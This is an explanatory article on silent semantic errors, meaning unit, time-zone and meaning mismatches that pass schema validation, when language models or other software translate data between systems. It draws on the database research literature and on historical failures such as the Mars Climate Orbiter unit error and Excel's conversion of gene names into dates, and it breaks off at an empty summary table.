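# Silent semantic translation errors when language models mediate between software systems

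## How a translation between systems can be wrong without raising an error

A silent semantic error occurs when a translation between two software systems changes the meaning of data or of a request, but every system involved reports success. For example, a temperature in Celsius may be entered in a field meant for Fahrenheit, and the receiving program stores it because 18.5 is a valid temperature on either scale. Programmers have made mistakes like this for as long as they have connected programs to each other, but large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now also convert records, write conversion code and send requests to other programs, often with nobody reading the result before another system acts on it.

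### What passes between two programs

Programs exchange data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests a program accepts and what it sends back. Web APIs mostly send data as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, as in `{"temperature_celsius": 18.5}`.

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that a message or database may contain. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a common language for writing schemas. Its `required` keyword lists the fields that must be present, `type` separates numbers from text, `minimum` and `maximum` limit a number, and `enum` lists the only values a field may take. A program called a validator checks a message against these rules, and a message that meets them all is schema-valid.

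If the temperature is missing, or arrives as the word "mild", the validator rejects the message and can report where the error is. If the temperature is a number in the wrong unit, the message passes. A better validator would not help, because the draft allows validation keywords to use only the schema and the input, so they cannot check the input against the record it came from. The draft leaves checks against outside data to separate software. According to the draft, structural validation alone "may be insufficient" for an application to use some values correctly.

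Syntactic interoperability requires agreement on formats and protocols, while semantic interoperability requires both sides to interpret the data in the same way (Marro and Torr, 2026, *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*). A validator tests the syntactic part, but interpreting a value also requires context that the value itself usually lacks, such as its unit, scale, currency, time zone or code list.

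### The case for using models as adapters

Two systems seldom describe the same thing in the same way, so engineers have to write an adapter, code that converts one system's data or calls into the form the other expects. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability* (Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that each adapter fits only one pair of systems. Connecting every pair among ten systems takes 45 adapters, or 90 if data flows in both directions. Standard formats only partly help, because a person still has to read the documentation, work out what each field means, and write, test and deploy the code. The paper cites digital health research that identifies the cost of this work as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of standards. It also notes that the Semantic Web, a decades-old effort to attach machine-readable meaning to data so that systems could interoperate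 without prior arrangement, was never fully adopted.

Marro and Torr, who first circulated their paper in June 2025, argue that language models remove most of this cost. A model can infer which fields in two schemas correspond and write the connecting code. If a company offers no API, a model can operate its website as a customer would. The best success rate they report on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. They conclude that interoperability is becoming cheap and very hard to prevent, which should weaken dominant platforms' hold on their users. One risk they list is "silent data corruption", which happens when a model invents a mapping between fields or leaves out an important one. They count it among the solvable engineering and governance problems.

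The argument is persuasive about the cost of building adapters but less useful on the cost of checking them. When an engineer writes an adapter by hand, slowly reading the documentation makes the job expensive, but it is also how the engineer notices, for example, that wind speed is in kilometres per hour. When a model writes the adapter, it takes over that reading too. The model may do it well, but the full saving is only real if some other check catches what the engineer would have caught.

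### Three arrangements

In direct conversion, the model itself writes the converted data for each message. Falcão and colleagues illustrate this with a record that holds the name "Alice J. Smith" and a target format with separate fields for first and family name. The model should return "Alice" and "Smith". The record doesn't mark which word is the family name, so the model has to infer this from its general knowledge of names. Relying on that knowledge makes the method flexible but also allows wrong guesses. Each message needs a new call to the model, and the output can vary between calls, so an error may appear in one record and not in the next.

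With a generated adapter, the model writes code once, and that code converts each message. In *SAGAI-MID*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) built software that sits between a client and a service and can work in either of these ways. To generate an adapter for a new pair of schemas, it calls the model three times and stores the resulting Python function. The function then runs in under a millisecond, with no further model calls. People can read and test the code, and it treats the same input the same way every time, but a wrong conversion factor spoils every record until somebody finds it. Which arrangement is more accurate has varied with the model and the task.

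In the remaining arrangement, a language model acts as an agent, working through a task by making tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request to another program, with named parameters. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside programs, gives each tool a name, an input schema and, optionally, an output schema. The model translates a person's request into parameters and then translates the result into an answer or the next call, with no adapter that anyone can inspect.

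The model may be able to read context that software can't enforce. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit includes a weather tool that returns temperature as a plain decimal number, with the unit, "Degrees Celsius", given only in a description beside the field. The tool returns humidity as a fraction between 0 and 1, but that range also appears only in the description. A server that returned 65.3 for a temperature in Fahrenheit and 72 for a humidity in percent would still satisfy the schema.

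### One weather record and its wrong translations

In one test of their software, Larsen and Moghaddam use a weather service that is moving to a new version of its API. For Amsterdam, the old version gives a temperature of 18.5 °C, a wind speed of 15.3 km/h and a time of 2026-06-23T14:30:00Z, where the Z means Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The new version has fields in degrees Fahrenheit, miles per hour and Unix seconds, the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC.

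The temperature is 18.5 × 9/5 + 32 = 65.3, the wind speed is 15.3 × 0.6214 ≈ 9.51, and the time is 1782225000. Every field is present and has the right type, so this output passes validation, as do all of the following.

| Field in the new version | Correct value | Wrong value that still validates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `temp_f` | 65.3 | 18.5 | Celsius figure copied unchanged |
| `wind_mph` | 9.51 | 15.3 | km/h figure copied unchanged |
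| `recorded_at` | 1782225000 | 1782217800 | 14:30 read as Amsterdam local time |
| `recorded_at` | 1782225000 | 1782225000000 | milliseconds in place of seconds |

Some of these mistakes are easier to notice than others. A temperature of 18.5 °F is −7.5 °C, and anyone who knows Amsterdam would doubt a hard frost there in late June. A range limit in the schema would not catch the error, because any range wide enough for a Dutch winter includes 18.5. The wind error is harder to notice because 15.3 mph is about 24.6 km/h, which is normal for a breezy day, so a person looking at the record would have no reason to question it.

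Amsterdam is two hours ahead of UTC in June, so 14:30 local time is 12:30 UTC and the wrong timestamp is 7,200 seconds early. In winter, the same misreading would make it only 3,600 seconds early. A patch that adds two hours would therefore correct the June timestamps but make the winter ones 3,600 seconds late.

The milliseconds value passes because "integer" in JSON Schema allows whole numbers of any size. Read as seconds, it falls in the year 58446. A `maximum` in the schema would reject it, and Python's standard date library, which stops at the year 9999, would raise an error when converting it to a date. A program that only sorts records by time would accept it and keep the record at the top of the list as the latest reading.

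### What makes an error silent, and what that costs

An error is silent only if no program raises an exception, the signal that running code cannot continue. The response must also have a success status, which on the web is usually code 200, and the value must be plausible enough for whatever handles it next to keep working. This last condition is a matter of degree. In the milliseconds case, the same number goes unnoticed in one receiving program but causes a visible error in another.

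*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation for an agent querying a commercial API. The server returns code 200 and a readable body both when a search matches nothing and when the server did not understand the search, and no field distinguishes the two. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) similarly defines a silent failure as a successful response whose content does not answer the request. Both papers deal largely with servers that drop or misread part of a query. In the weather example, every program works as designed and the error is entirely in the conversion, but the receiving system also gets no sign of it. Li and colleagues add that an empty result looks suspicious to a careful reader, while a long list of believable records that ignores one search condition does not.

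Loud failures, which raise errors, remain common when models call tools. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) distinguishes calls to nonexistent tools, which raise errors at runtime, from well-formed output that is incompatible with the application's own rules, which fails silently. Providers have been eliminating some of the loud failures. OpenAI promises in its developer guide that its Structured Outputs feature makes a model's output adhere to a given schema. This guarantee is useful but covers only form. It prevents missing fields and wrong types, which a validator would have caught anyway, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be silent.

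A loud failure usually does less harm than a silent one because it stops the work where the mistake happened and gives a person or program a chance to correct it. The Model Context Protocol relies on this. When a tool cannot carry out a call because a date has the wrong format or a value is out of range, it returns an error flag and an explanation so that the model can adjust the parameters and try again. According to a proposal to clarify the protocol's error rules, models are good at such repairs if they receive the error message. A silent failure produces no message to prompt a repair, and in tests by Li and colleagues, models noticed 12% of silent failures and repaired none. The wrong value then spreads into reports and other databases, and whoever finds it has to trace every copy.

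A best-effort translation is a poor choice where it might put a Celsius figure in a Fahrenheit field, because the people who use the data can at least see when a value is missing. Larsen and Moghaddam, however, hold that in live systems "a failed transformation is worse than a best-effort one", and their software ends with a set of fixed rules that always produces some output. That is reasonable for a display board that can tolerate a rough reading.

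### Counting correct translations

The usual score in this research is pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets fully correct on its first attempt. Falcão and colleagues allow only one attempt because they envision systems that convert unfamiliar data as it arrives, with no earlier examples. Larsen and Moghaddam compare each output with a reference answer and accept numbers within 0.01 of it, so a weather record with the right temperature and time but 15.3 in the wind field scores zero. On this record, the six models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, averaged 0.56 with direct conversion and 0.78 with generated adapters. The evaluation dates from February 2026, and newer models have come out since.

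Pass@1 counts silent errors because the experimenters know the right answers in advance. A company running the same conversion on live data has no such answers to check against. Pass@1 also doesn't distinguish silent errors from visible ones. A crash and a wrong value of 18.5 returned without an error both count as failures, so a pass@1 of 0.78 doesn't show how many of the 22 failed conversions in every hundred would have passed a validator.

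## Why data does not carry its own meaning

A company converting live data has no answer key, and the data alone often can't show whether a conversion was right. Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed, because large organisations already had many separately built systems that needed each other's records. *Using Semantic Values to Facilitate Interoperability Among Heterogeneous Information Systems* (Sciore, Siegel and Rosenthal, 1994) gives the example of a trade price of 101.25. To use it, a reader has to know its currency, its scale factor, and whether it is the latest price or the closing price. According to the paper, such information is often deep in system manuals or in users' minds. It can also change while the data's format stays the same, for example if unemployment figures start to include military personnel.

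### Seven kinds of semantic conflict

Two systems have a semantic conflict when they record the same thing under different conventions, or different things under the same name. *Towards a Management Framework for Data Semantic Conflicts* (Yahalom and Madnick, 1997) uses Cheng Hian Goh's classification, which separates these conflicts from differences in data types and table structure. Goh lists naming conflicts, scaling and unit conflicts, and "confounding" conflicts, in which sources treat distinct concepts as one. A finer division gives seven kinds. The examples come from Yahalom and Madnick or from Sciore and colleagues, except in the missing-value row.

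| Conflict | In one system | In the other |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Operating income is in the field `Op-Income` | The same figure is in `Optg-Income` |
| Unit and scale | Exxon's 1995 sales are 121,804,000, in thousands of dollars | The same sales are 121,804,000,000, in dollars |
| Time reference | General Motors has 745,000 employees, on the last day of 1995 | It has 709,000, the average over 1995 |
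| Code list | The letter A is 65, in the ASCII character code | The letter A is 193, in the EBCDIC character code |
| Granularity | A company's location is "Paris" | Its location is "France" |
| Missing-value convention | A sensor log has 0 where the sensor took no reading | 0 is a reading |
| One word for two concepts | "Employees" includes temporary staff | "Employees" means permanent staff only |

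When two fields have different names but the same meaning, an analyst may fail to find available data. Yahalom and Madnick point out that if the fields share a name but differ in meaning, the analyst still gets a result, but it is wrong.

Yahalom and Madnick's main case is Primark, a company that sold financial data. In November 1996, its website listed the top 25 US companies and the top 25 companies worldwide, using a different Primark database for each list. Kelly Services, which supplies temporary workers, ranked third in the United States with 660,600 employees but was missing from the worldwide list because the second database recorded only 5,600. Only the first database counted non-permanent staff and the staff of subsidiaries, so each number was correct under its own definition. Yahalom and Madnick found 44 inconsistencies of this kind across five pairs of Primark's lists.

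No fixed factor turns 660,600 into 5,600. Some definitional conflicts can be resolved with the right extra figure. Exxon's sales were $121.8 billion in one database and $108.0 billion in the other, and the difference was the $13.8 billion it had collected in excise tax. Other conflicts can't be resolved this way, since a headcount on 31 December does not determine the average for the year. Yahalom and Madnick also found that one employee column held the yearly average for some companies and the year-end count for others, so any single description of that column would have been wrong for some of its rows.

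### Pairing each value with a context

Sciore and colleagues proposed that systems exchange semantic values, which are plain values paired with their contexts. They write a context as a list of properties, so `1.25(Periodicity = 'quarterly', Currency = 'US dollars')` is a quarterly dividend of $1.25. Programming languages can attach a unit to a number through its type, but Sciore and colleagues consider this impractical when meaning has several dimensions, because an amount in thousands of yen would need its own type.

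Each property has a conversion function that converts a value from one setting of the property to another. Given 4, "feet" and "inches", the length function returns 48. If a context has several properties, the functions run one after another. For example, to convert 40 feet to tens of inches, the first function converts 40 feet to 480 inches, and the second divides 480 by the scale factor of 10 to get 48.

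Some conversions are impossible, and some change more than the notation. A function can convert the city "Paris" to the country "France" but cannot recover the city from the country. In ASCII the digit 0 has a lower number than the letter A (48 against 65), while in EBCDIC it has a higher one (240 against 193), so sorting by these numbers gives a different order in each system. Some pairs of settings also have no single right conversion function. Some applications can treat the latest trade price as the closing price, while others need a formula to estimate one from the other or should refuse to compare them. Each of these choices can be reasonable, depending on how the application will use the data.

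A program called a context mediator handles every exchange. It compares the source value's context with the context the receiver requested, then finds and applies the conversion functions. If the receiver requests a latest trade price in dollars and the source supplies 30, labeled only as yen, the mediator rejects the request because the source didn't specify what kind of price it was. An ordinary adapter would convert the currency and pass the number on.

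This protection also depends on the receiver, because the mediator ignores any property that the receiver's context leaves out. Under the paper's definitions, 40 feet equals 40 metres for a receiver that declares a scale factor but no unit. If the source omits a property, the exchange stops with an error, but an omission by the receiver can let a wrong value through silently. Precision is as easy to leave out as a unit. Rosenthal and Sciore's *Description, Conversion, and Planning for Semantic Interoperability* gives the example of a source whose 70 means 70 metres with a 20% error and a receiver that must not read it as exactly 70 feet.

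Goh, Bressan and colleagues (1997) built a prototype on this idea, described in *Context Interchange*. In their example, a user asks which companies have revenue above their expenses. One database lists the revenue of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, as 1,000,000, and another lists its expenses as 5,000,000. The query compares the two numbers and returns an empty list, without an error. But the first database uses each company's home currency, and counts in thousands if that currency is the yen, while the second always uses dollars with no scaling. At the paper's exchange rate, NTT's revenue is 1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.0096 = $9,600,000, which is more than its $5,000,000 in expenses, so the company belongs in the answer.

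The user doesn't need to know these conventions. The mediator rewrites the query into three branches, for amounts in dollars, yen and all other currencies, and looks up the exchange rates in another source. The rewritten query returns NTT with revenue of 9,600,000. A user can also ask about the conventions, such as which companies have a scale factor different from the one the user assumes.

Each source declares only its own conventions, and the mediator resolves conflicts between any two sources when a query arrives. Ten systems therefore need ten declarations and a shared set of conversion functions, instead of an adapter for every pair.

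### Why a checker needs more than the value and the output

Suppose a source sends a value *v* that should be interpreted in context *c*, the receiver uses context *t*, and *f*(*v*, *c*, *t*) is the correct conversion. An output *w* is a silent semantic error if every program reports success and *w* satisfies the target schema, but *w* ≠ *f*(*v*, *c*, *t*). The schema check uses only *w*, but checking whether *w* is correct also requires *c*, which is often not in the message.

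Suppose that *v* is valid in two contexts, *c*₁ and *c*₂, whose correct conversions differ but both satisfy the schema. The converter uses *c*₁ and outputs *w* = *f*(*v*, *c*₁, *t*), which is right if the true context is *c*₁ and a silent error if it is *c*₂. A checker that receives only *v* and *w* has identical input in both cases, so it accepts the pair with the same probability *p* in each. It therefore misses the error with probability *p* when the true context is *c*₂, and raises a false alarm with probability 1 − *p* when it is *c*₁. These probabilities add up to 1, so the checker does no better than a coin toss. This holds whether the checker is a fixed rule, a person or any future model.

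The same date string can mean different days in different systems. Among Yahalom and Madnick's example sources, most write the last day of 1995 as 31/12/95 and one writes it as 12/31/95. Each of these strings can be read only one way, because there is no month 31. But 03/04/95 is 3 April in one convention and 4 March in the other. In a non-leap year, 132 of the 365 days are ambiguous in this way. Converting the date back to its original format doesn't reveal a misreading, because a program that reads and writes 03/04/95 with the day first will return the same string whichever date the source meant.

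A useful check therefore has to use information from outside the data. The simplest kind is a declaration, such as a note from the supplier that the day comes first in dates. A declaration may be false, or true of only some rows, as with the mixed employee column.

Further data can also settle the question. If another row in the same file has 31/12/95, the day comes first throughout, provided the file keeps to one convention. *ConStruM* (Chen, Zhang and Jagadish, 2026) gives an example from a hospital database with a column named `CHARTTIME`. On its own, the column could match a target field for when staff observed something or one for when they recorded it. The neighbouring column, `STORETIME`, holds the time when staff entered or validated the observation, so `CHARTTIME` must be the time of the observation.

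The remaining possibility is a judgement from a person who knows the supplier or from a model with relevant general knowledge, such as that Amsterdam rarely freezes in June. A base rate can also inform the judgement, but if 95% of a supplier's files put the day first, a checker that always assumes this will be wrong about the other 5%. The judgement has to be independent of the original conversion, because a second model that reads the same ambiguous string and shares the first model's tendencies will probably make the same guess.

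This argument applies only when a value is ambiguous and the checker lacks the context to interpret it. If the source field is named `temperature_celsius` and the target field is named `temp_f`, the names give the units, and a checker that reads them can tell that 18.5 should have been converted. How many real errors come with such evidence is an empirical question.

### When the source does not contain the answer

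Declaring a context helps when the meaning of a source value is unclear, but sometimes the source has no value for a field in the target. *Foundations of Data Exchange and Metadata Management* (Arenas, 2016) gives an example in which a program must convert a table of workers and salaries into a table of employees and departments. The source lists the salaries of Ron, John and Paul but not their departments.

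Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2005), in *Data exchange*, worked out what a program should produce in such cases. Some of them had helped to build Clio, a prototype that translated data between schemas, and they had designed its output mostly by intuition. In their theory, a mapping is a set of rules that the source and target must satisfy together. The rule for Arenas's example is

Worker(*n*, *s*) → ∃*d* Emp(*n*, *d*)

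which means that for every worker *n* with salary *s*, the target must contain *n* with some department *d*. Any target database that obeys the mapping and the target's own constraints is a solution. Putting the three men in departments D1, D2 and D3 is a solution, and so is putting them all in D1. Even adding a fourth employee, Ringo, breaks no rule.

Fagin and colleagues argue that a program should choose a universal solution, which contains only what the source and the rules imply. Where the rules require a value that the source does not determine, the program inserts a labelled null, an unknown usually written ⊥. The result here is (Ron, ⊥₁), (John, ⊥₂) and (Paul, ⊥₃). Formally, a solution is universal if, for every other solution, its unknowns can be replaced consistently so that all its rows appear in that other solution. The table with D1, D2 and D3 fails this test because its departments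 are fixed values, which cannot be replaced. A table with the same ⊥ in all three rows also fails, because it implies that the men share a department.

Marked unknowns also limit which answers to a later query are certain. In the theory, an answer is certain only if it holds in every solution. "Who is an employee?" has the certain answers Ron, John and Paul, and "Who works in D1?" has none. The marks ⊥₁ and ⊥₂ are different but may stand for the same department, so a program would be wrong to conclude from them that Ron and John work in different departments.

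If a target constraint later requires ⊥₁ to equal a known department, the procedure replaces ⊥₁ with that department everywhere it occurs. If a constraint requires two different known values to be equal, the procedure stops and reports failure. The procedure treats an invented D1 as a known value, so D1 causes a visible conflict only if a constraint requires it to equal a different known value. Otherwise it stays in the database and looks like any other department.

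Language models are often used to fill in missing values. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the data-cleaning tasks that researchers now give to models, alongside standardising dates and matching schemas. Filling gaps can be sensible in a statistical analysis whose readers know about it. But if a model translating between systems fills in Ron's missing department as "Engineering", the row is valid and may even be correct, yet nothing marks the department as a guess rather than something a person recorded.

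A target schema's constraints can favor guessing a missing value over marking it unknown. Fagin and colleagues describe a source with one row, which lists department CS, manager Mary and employee E003. The target requires an ID number for each manager, and the source gives none for Mary. The target also requires every manager to appear in the employee table with a department, and every department to have a manager. If the program marks Mary's ID as unknown, it has to add an unknown employee in an unknown department, which needs an unknown manager, and so on without end. Giving Mary the ID E003 satisfies every constraint, although nothing in the source shows that Mary is employee E003. To avoid the endless case, Fagin and colleagues identify a class of constraints for which the process of filling in unknowns always finishes.

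The same pressure exists in JSON in a much simpler form. If a schema requires a department and accepts only text, a model whose output must follow the schema cannot return a null, so it will probably write a plausible department name. Allowing null in that field takes the schema's author almost no effort, though the receiving program then has to handle it.

### Why declared contexts spread less than hoped

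Researchers had a workable design for context mediation by 1997, yet most systems still exchange bare values, partly because mediation takes labour. In *Discovering and Reconciling Semantic Conflicts*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (1997) observe that existing approaches needed people to detect possible conflicts and define how to resolve them. Goh and Madnick, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to design context interchange, which reduces this work to one description per source. Somebody still has to find out what each column means, however. The systems also need a shared vocabulary for their properties, which Sciore and colleagues call a complex technical and organisational problem.

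Data providers may also have little incentive to standardize or document their conventions. Yahalom and Madnick note that providers may compete with each other and serve customers with different needs. Changing conventions would disrupt existing programs and established users' habits. A provider that documents its conventions in machine-readable form pays for the work, but much of the benefit goes to people who combine its data with a rival's.

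The Semantic Web had similar problems on a larger scale. According to Falcão and colleagues, critics have complained of high adoption costs, called it a niche technology and warned that advances in AI could make it redundant. Its defenders point to its adoption. The overview *Semantic Web* (2024) lists uses in search engines, data integration, businesses and machine learning, particularly of knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn have built knowledge graphs. The technology has done well inside organisations that control their own data, but has done less to help systems from unrelated organisations interpret each other's data without prior agreement.

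The prediction that AI will make declarations redundant is only partly convincing. A model can read a manual and work out that a column is in thousands of yen, which removes much of the labour that held context interchange back. But it cannot recover a convention that nobody wrote down and the data does not reveal. Where the manual does contain the answer, it would make sense for the model to record it once as a declaration that people and programs can check, rather than infer the unit again for every message.

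## Interface failures before language models

Recording a convention helps only if someone later checks the data against it. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 after its navigators relied on a file with data in the wrong unit, even though a written specification gave the correct one. That loss and four other failures, in a bridge, a hospital record system, genetics papers and a digital currency, happened without language models. Investigators and researchers have documented how each error got through and what exposed it.

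### A thruster file in the wrong unit

The Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft (Lloyd, 1999, *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*), controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pushing on its solar panel gradually added momentum to the wheels, and the spacecraft had to fire small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off its path, so ground software calculated the firing's impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file. Lockheed Martin operated the spacecraft from Denver, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California used the file to work out the trajectory.

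NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to the unit in that file. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. The navigation software read the values as newton-seconds, so it underestimated every firing by a factor of about 4.45, the number of newtons in one pound of force.

For the first four months of the flight, almost half the journey, the navigators could not use the file because it had format errors and wrong data on the spacecraft's orientation. They relied on emails from Lockheed Martin announcing each firing and estimated the effects themselves. Engineers had fixed the format by April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the file also understated the effect of the firings, an error that the more visible faults had hidden.

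Nobody identified the cause over the next five months, partly because the error was hard to measure. The Doppler shift of the radio signal shows motion only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because engineers had dropped a daily flip of the spacecraft that would have cancelled the momentum, and nobody told the navigation team.

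There were still warning signs. The navigators calculated the trajectory from Doppler data, from distance data and from both together, and the Doppler-only version consistently put the craft's path closer to Mars. They discussed such conflicts by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting problems. The last planned course correction, on September 15, aimed for a closest approach of 226 km. During the following week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km, still above the 80 km that the craft could survive. Staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared one and did not attempt it.

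The orbiter disappeared behind Mars on September 23 and never sent another signal. Four days later the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and by September 29 the team had found the unit error. With the correct unit, the calculated closest approach was 57 km.

An end-to-end test that followed one known firing from the thruster data to the trajectory would have caught the mistake, but NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had run one. A second check was available during the flight, because the spacecraft's own software correctly calculated the effect of each firing in metric units and routinely sent the results to Earth. The navigators learned of this data only long after launch. Dividing the spacecraft's figures by those produced on the ground would have given about 4.45 every time, which many engineers would recognise as the number of newtons in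 a pound-force.

### A bridge with the correction on the wrong side

Laufenburg is two towns, one Swiss and one German, on opposite banks of the Rhine. Switzerland measures heights from the level of the Mediterranean and Germany from that of the North Sea, so their official heights for the same point differ by 27 cm, according to Schweizer Gemeinde (2016), a magazine for Swiss local governments. The planners of a new bridge corrected for the difference, but presumably with the wrong sign, and the two parts of the bridge ended up differing in height by 54 cm.

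If a height *h* in one system is *h* + 27 cm in the other, the wrong sign gives *h* − 27 cm, which is off by 54 cm. Leaving the height unconverted would have caused half that error. A reviewer who checked only that the plans included a correction of the right size would have approved them. Converting the result back wouldn't have revealed the error either, because someone who believes the conversion subtracts 27 cm will add 27 cm to reverse it and recover the original height exactly.

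Checking the units would not have caught the error, since both countries use metres, and a height that is 54 cm off doesn't look odd. The planners needed a reference point with a known height in both systems. Converting one of its heights and comparing the result with the other would have exposed the sign error before construction. Instead, the error showed up in the bridge itself. The builders adjusted the structure, and it opened on December 18, 2004, with a road that rises slightly towards the middle.

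### Hospital orders that reached nobody

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), thousands of medical orders went to the wrong place. The VA medical center in Spokane, Washington, adopted a new electronic record system from Cerner, now part of Oracle, on October 24, 2020. When clinicians ordered a scan or a follow-up appointment, they chose a location from a drop-down list. The list showed every location, but the software linked each type of order to only some of them. If a clinician chose an unlinked location, the system accepted the order and indicated success, but moved the order to a list called the "unknown queue".

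*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports that more than 11,000 orders had gone undelivered by June 2021, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services. Hospital staff could not see the queue directly, and a VA leader compared the system to a post office that hides undeliverable mail behind a bush.

VA clinicians made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 cases of harm, of which they classed 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a plan for suicide and was then admitted to hospital. The label "minor" understates the harm in some of the other cases, such as that of a patient with uncontrolled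 diabetes who waited 14 months for an appointment.

Four days after the launch, a radiology technician gave the first warning by reporting lost orders to Cerner. Patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 lost orders. Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a help forum since at least 2014, but the inspectors found no evidence that the company had given the VA usable information about the queue before the launch.

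The VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the findings, attributing unfulfilled orders mainly to human error, such as data entry mistakes. He also objected to including the radiology orders, which he said were not unfilled. The inspectors replied that radiology staff had to deal with each of those orders, and that the system had offered clinicians invalid choices and then confirmed them. The inspectors have the better case on the cause, because clinicians had no way to tell which locations were linked, while the software had that information and used it to divert the orders.

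The VA's old system had a suitable check, which warned clinicians about an invalid order and stopped them from signing it. Cerner removed the unlinked locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022, but orders continued to reach the queue. In June 2022 a VA official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning. Regularly comparing the orders clinicians signed with those each service received would have revealed the undelivered orders, whatever the cause.

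### Genes that became dates

Spreadsheet programs infer what type of data each cell contains. Microsoft Excel treats the gene symbol SEPT2 as a date and changes it to 2-Sep. It treats the identifier 2310009E13 as a number in scientific notation and changes it to 2.31E+13. Researchers described the problem in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reported such errors in 704 (19.6%) of 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015.

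In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%. They had expected the publicity to have reduced the problem. They searched a wider range of journals and detected more kinds of error, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the problem had grown. Within their sample, the share was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020, with no clear trend in between.

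Trying to repair a converted gene name can make matters worse. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900. If a user sees 2-Sep in a column of genes and changes the cell's format to text or number, the date turns into a five-digit number. A SEPT2 entered in 2016 would become 42615, which is harder to recognise as a former gene name than 2-Sep. Abeysooriya and colleagues added this kind of error to their search and found it in about 16% of the affected files in a subset they examined.

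The conversion also depends on the computer's language settings. AGO2 became Aug-02 in a few papers, probably because August is *agosto* in Italian and Spanish, and TAMM41 became Jan-41 in another, apparently because January is *tammikuu* in Finnish. Software updates also changed which programs converted gene names. Google Sheets did not convert them in the 2016 study but did in the 2021 study, and by then LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, had stopped.

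A plain text file has no standard way to declare that a column contains names, so the spreadsheet infers the column's type unless the user sets it during import. Checking afterwards is also easy, because sorting the column brings the dates and numbers to the top. Ziemann and colleagues found some errors in the first few lines of a file, which suggests that nobody had checked.

The damage can be permanent if it is discovered late. Of the 987 affected files in the 2016 study, 166 had no other information that would let a reader recover the original names. According to the paper on *Gene Updater*, a tool that repairs these files, Mar-01 may have been either MARC1 or MARCH1, and only another column can show which gene was meant. Other scientists reuse these lists and may not know that a gene is missing, so the errors can matter even if, as some researchers argue, they rarely affect the original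 paper's conclusions.

The committee that names human genes eventually changed the symbols that Excel was converting to dates. *Genenames.org* explains that the problem was too widespread to solve by advising users to adjust their Excel settings. MARCH1 became MARCHF1, SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and DEC1 became DELEC1. The committee changed 27 symbols in all, according to *The importance of being the HGNC*. Genes in other species still have vulnerable names, and old symbols take years to disappear. In a sample of files from papers published in June 2022, *Gene Updater* reports date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene symbols.

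### Three hundred trillion dollars

PYUSD is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for one US dollar. Paxos issues it for PayPal. On October 15, 2025, Paxos created 300 trillion tokens, worth more at face value than the world's annual economic output. It had apparently meant to create 300 million. DL News' *Paxos' $300tn stablecoin blunder sparks confusion amid firm's trust charter bid* infers this because the same account destroyed 300 million tokens minutes before the error and created 300 million after reversing it.

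The amount was exactly one million times too large, which suggests a unit conversion error. The token's software counts in millionths of a token, so it records 300 million tokens as 3 × 10¹⁴ units. The most likely explanation, from Falk's *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted*, is that an employee typed the amount in these small units and a form that expected whole tokens multiplied it by a million again, giving 3 × 10²⁰ units, or 300 trillion tokens. Paxos's form is not public, so this remains an inference. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Payments Innovation Conference* (2025), Paxos's chief executive, Charles Cascarilla, blames a rarely used manual process for the wrong amount, which fits Falk's explanation but does not confirm it.

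Cascarilla said that Paxos knew of the error within "a minute or two". Paxos destroyed the tokens about 22 minutes after creating them, and they never left its accounts. A security specialist quoted by DL News considered 22 minutes slow, but the response was still far quicker than in the other cases because the amount was absurd and anyone could see it on a public ledger.

Falk suggests limits on how much an account can create at once or over a period, a second approval for large amounts, and a warning if the amount exceeds all the dollars in circulation. Any of these could have stopped the creation of 300 trillion tokens. But if Paxos had wanted to create 300 tokens, the same slip would have produced 300 million, the amount it actually needed that day, so a fixed limit that allowed normal business would have let the error through. Labelling the form's input field with its unit, and showing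 the final amount in dollars before approval, would help with both small and large amounts.

### How the five errors differ

| Case | Kind of error | Where the right convention was | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
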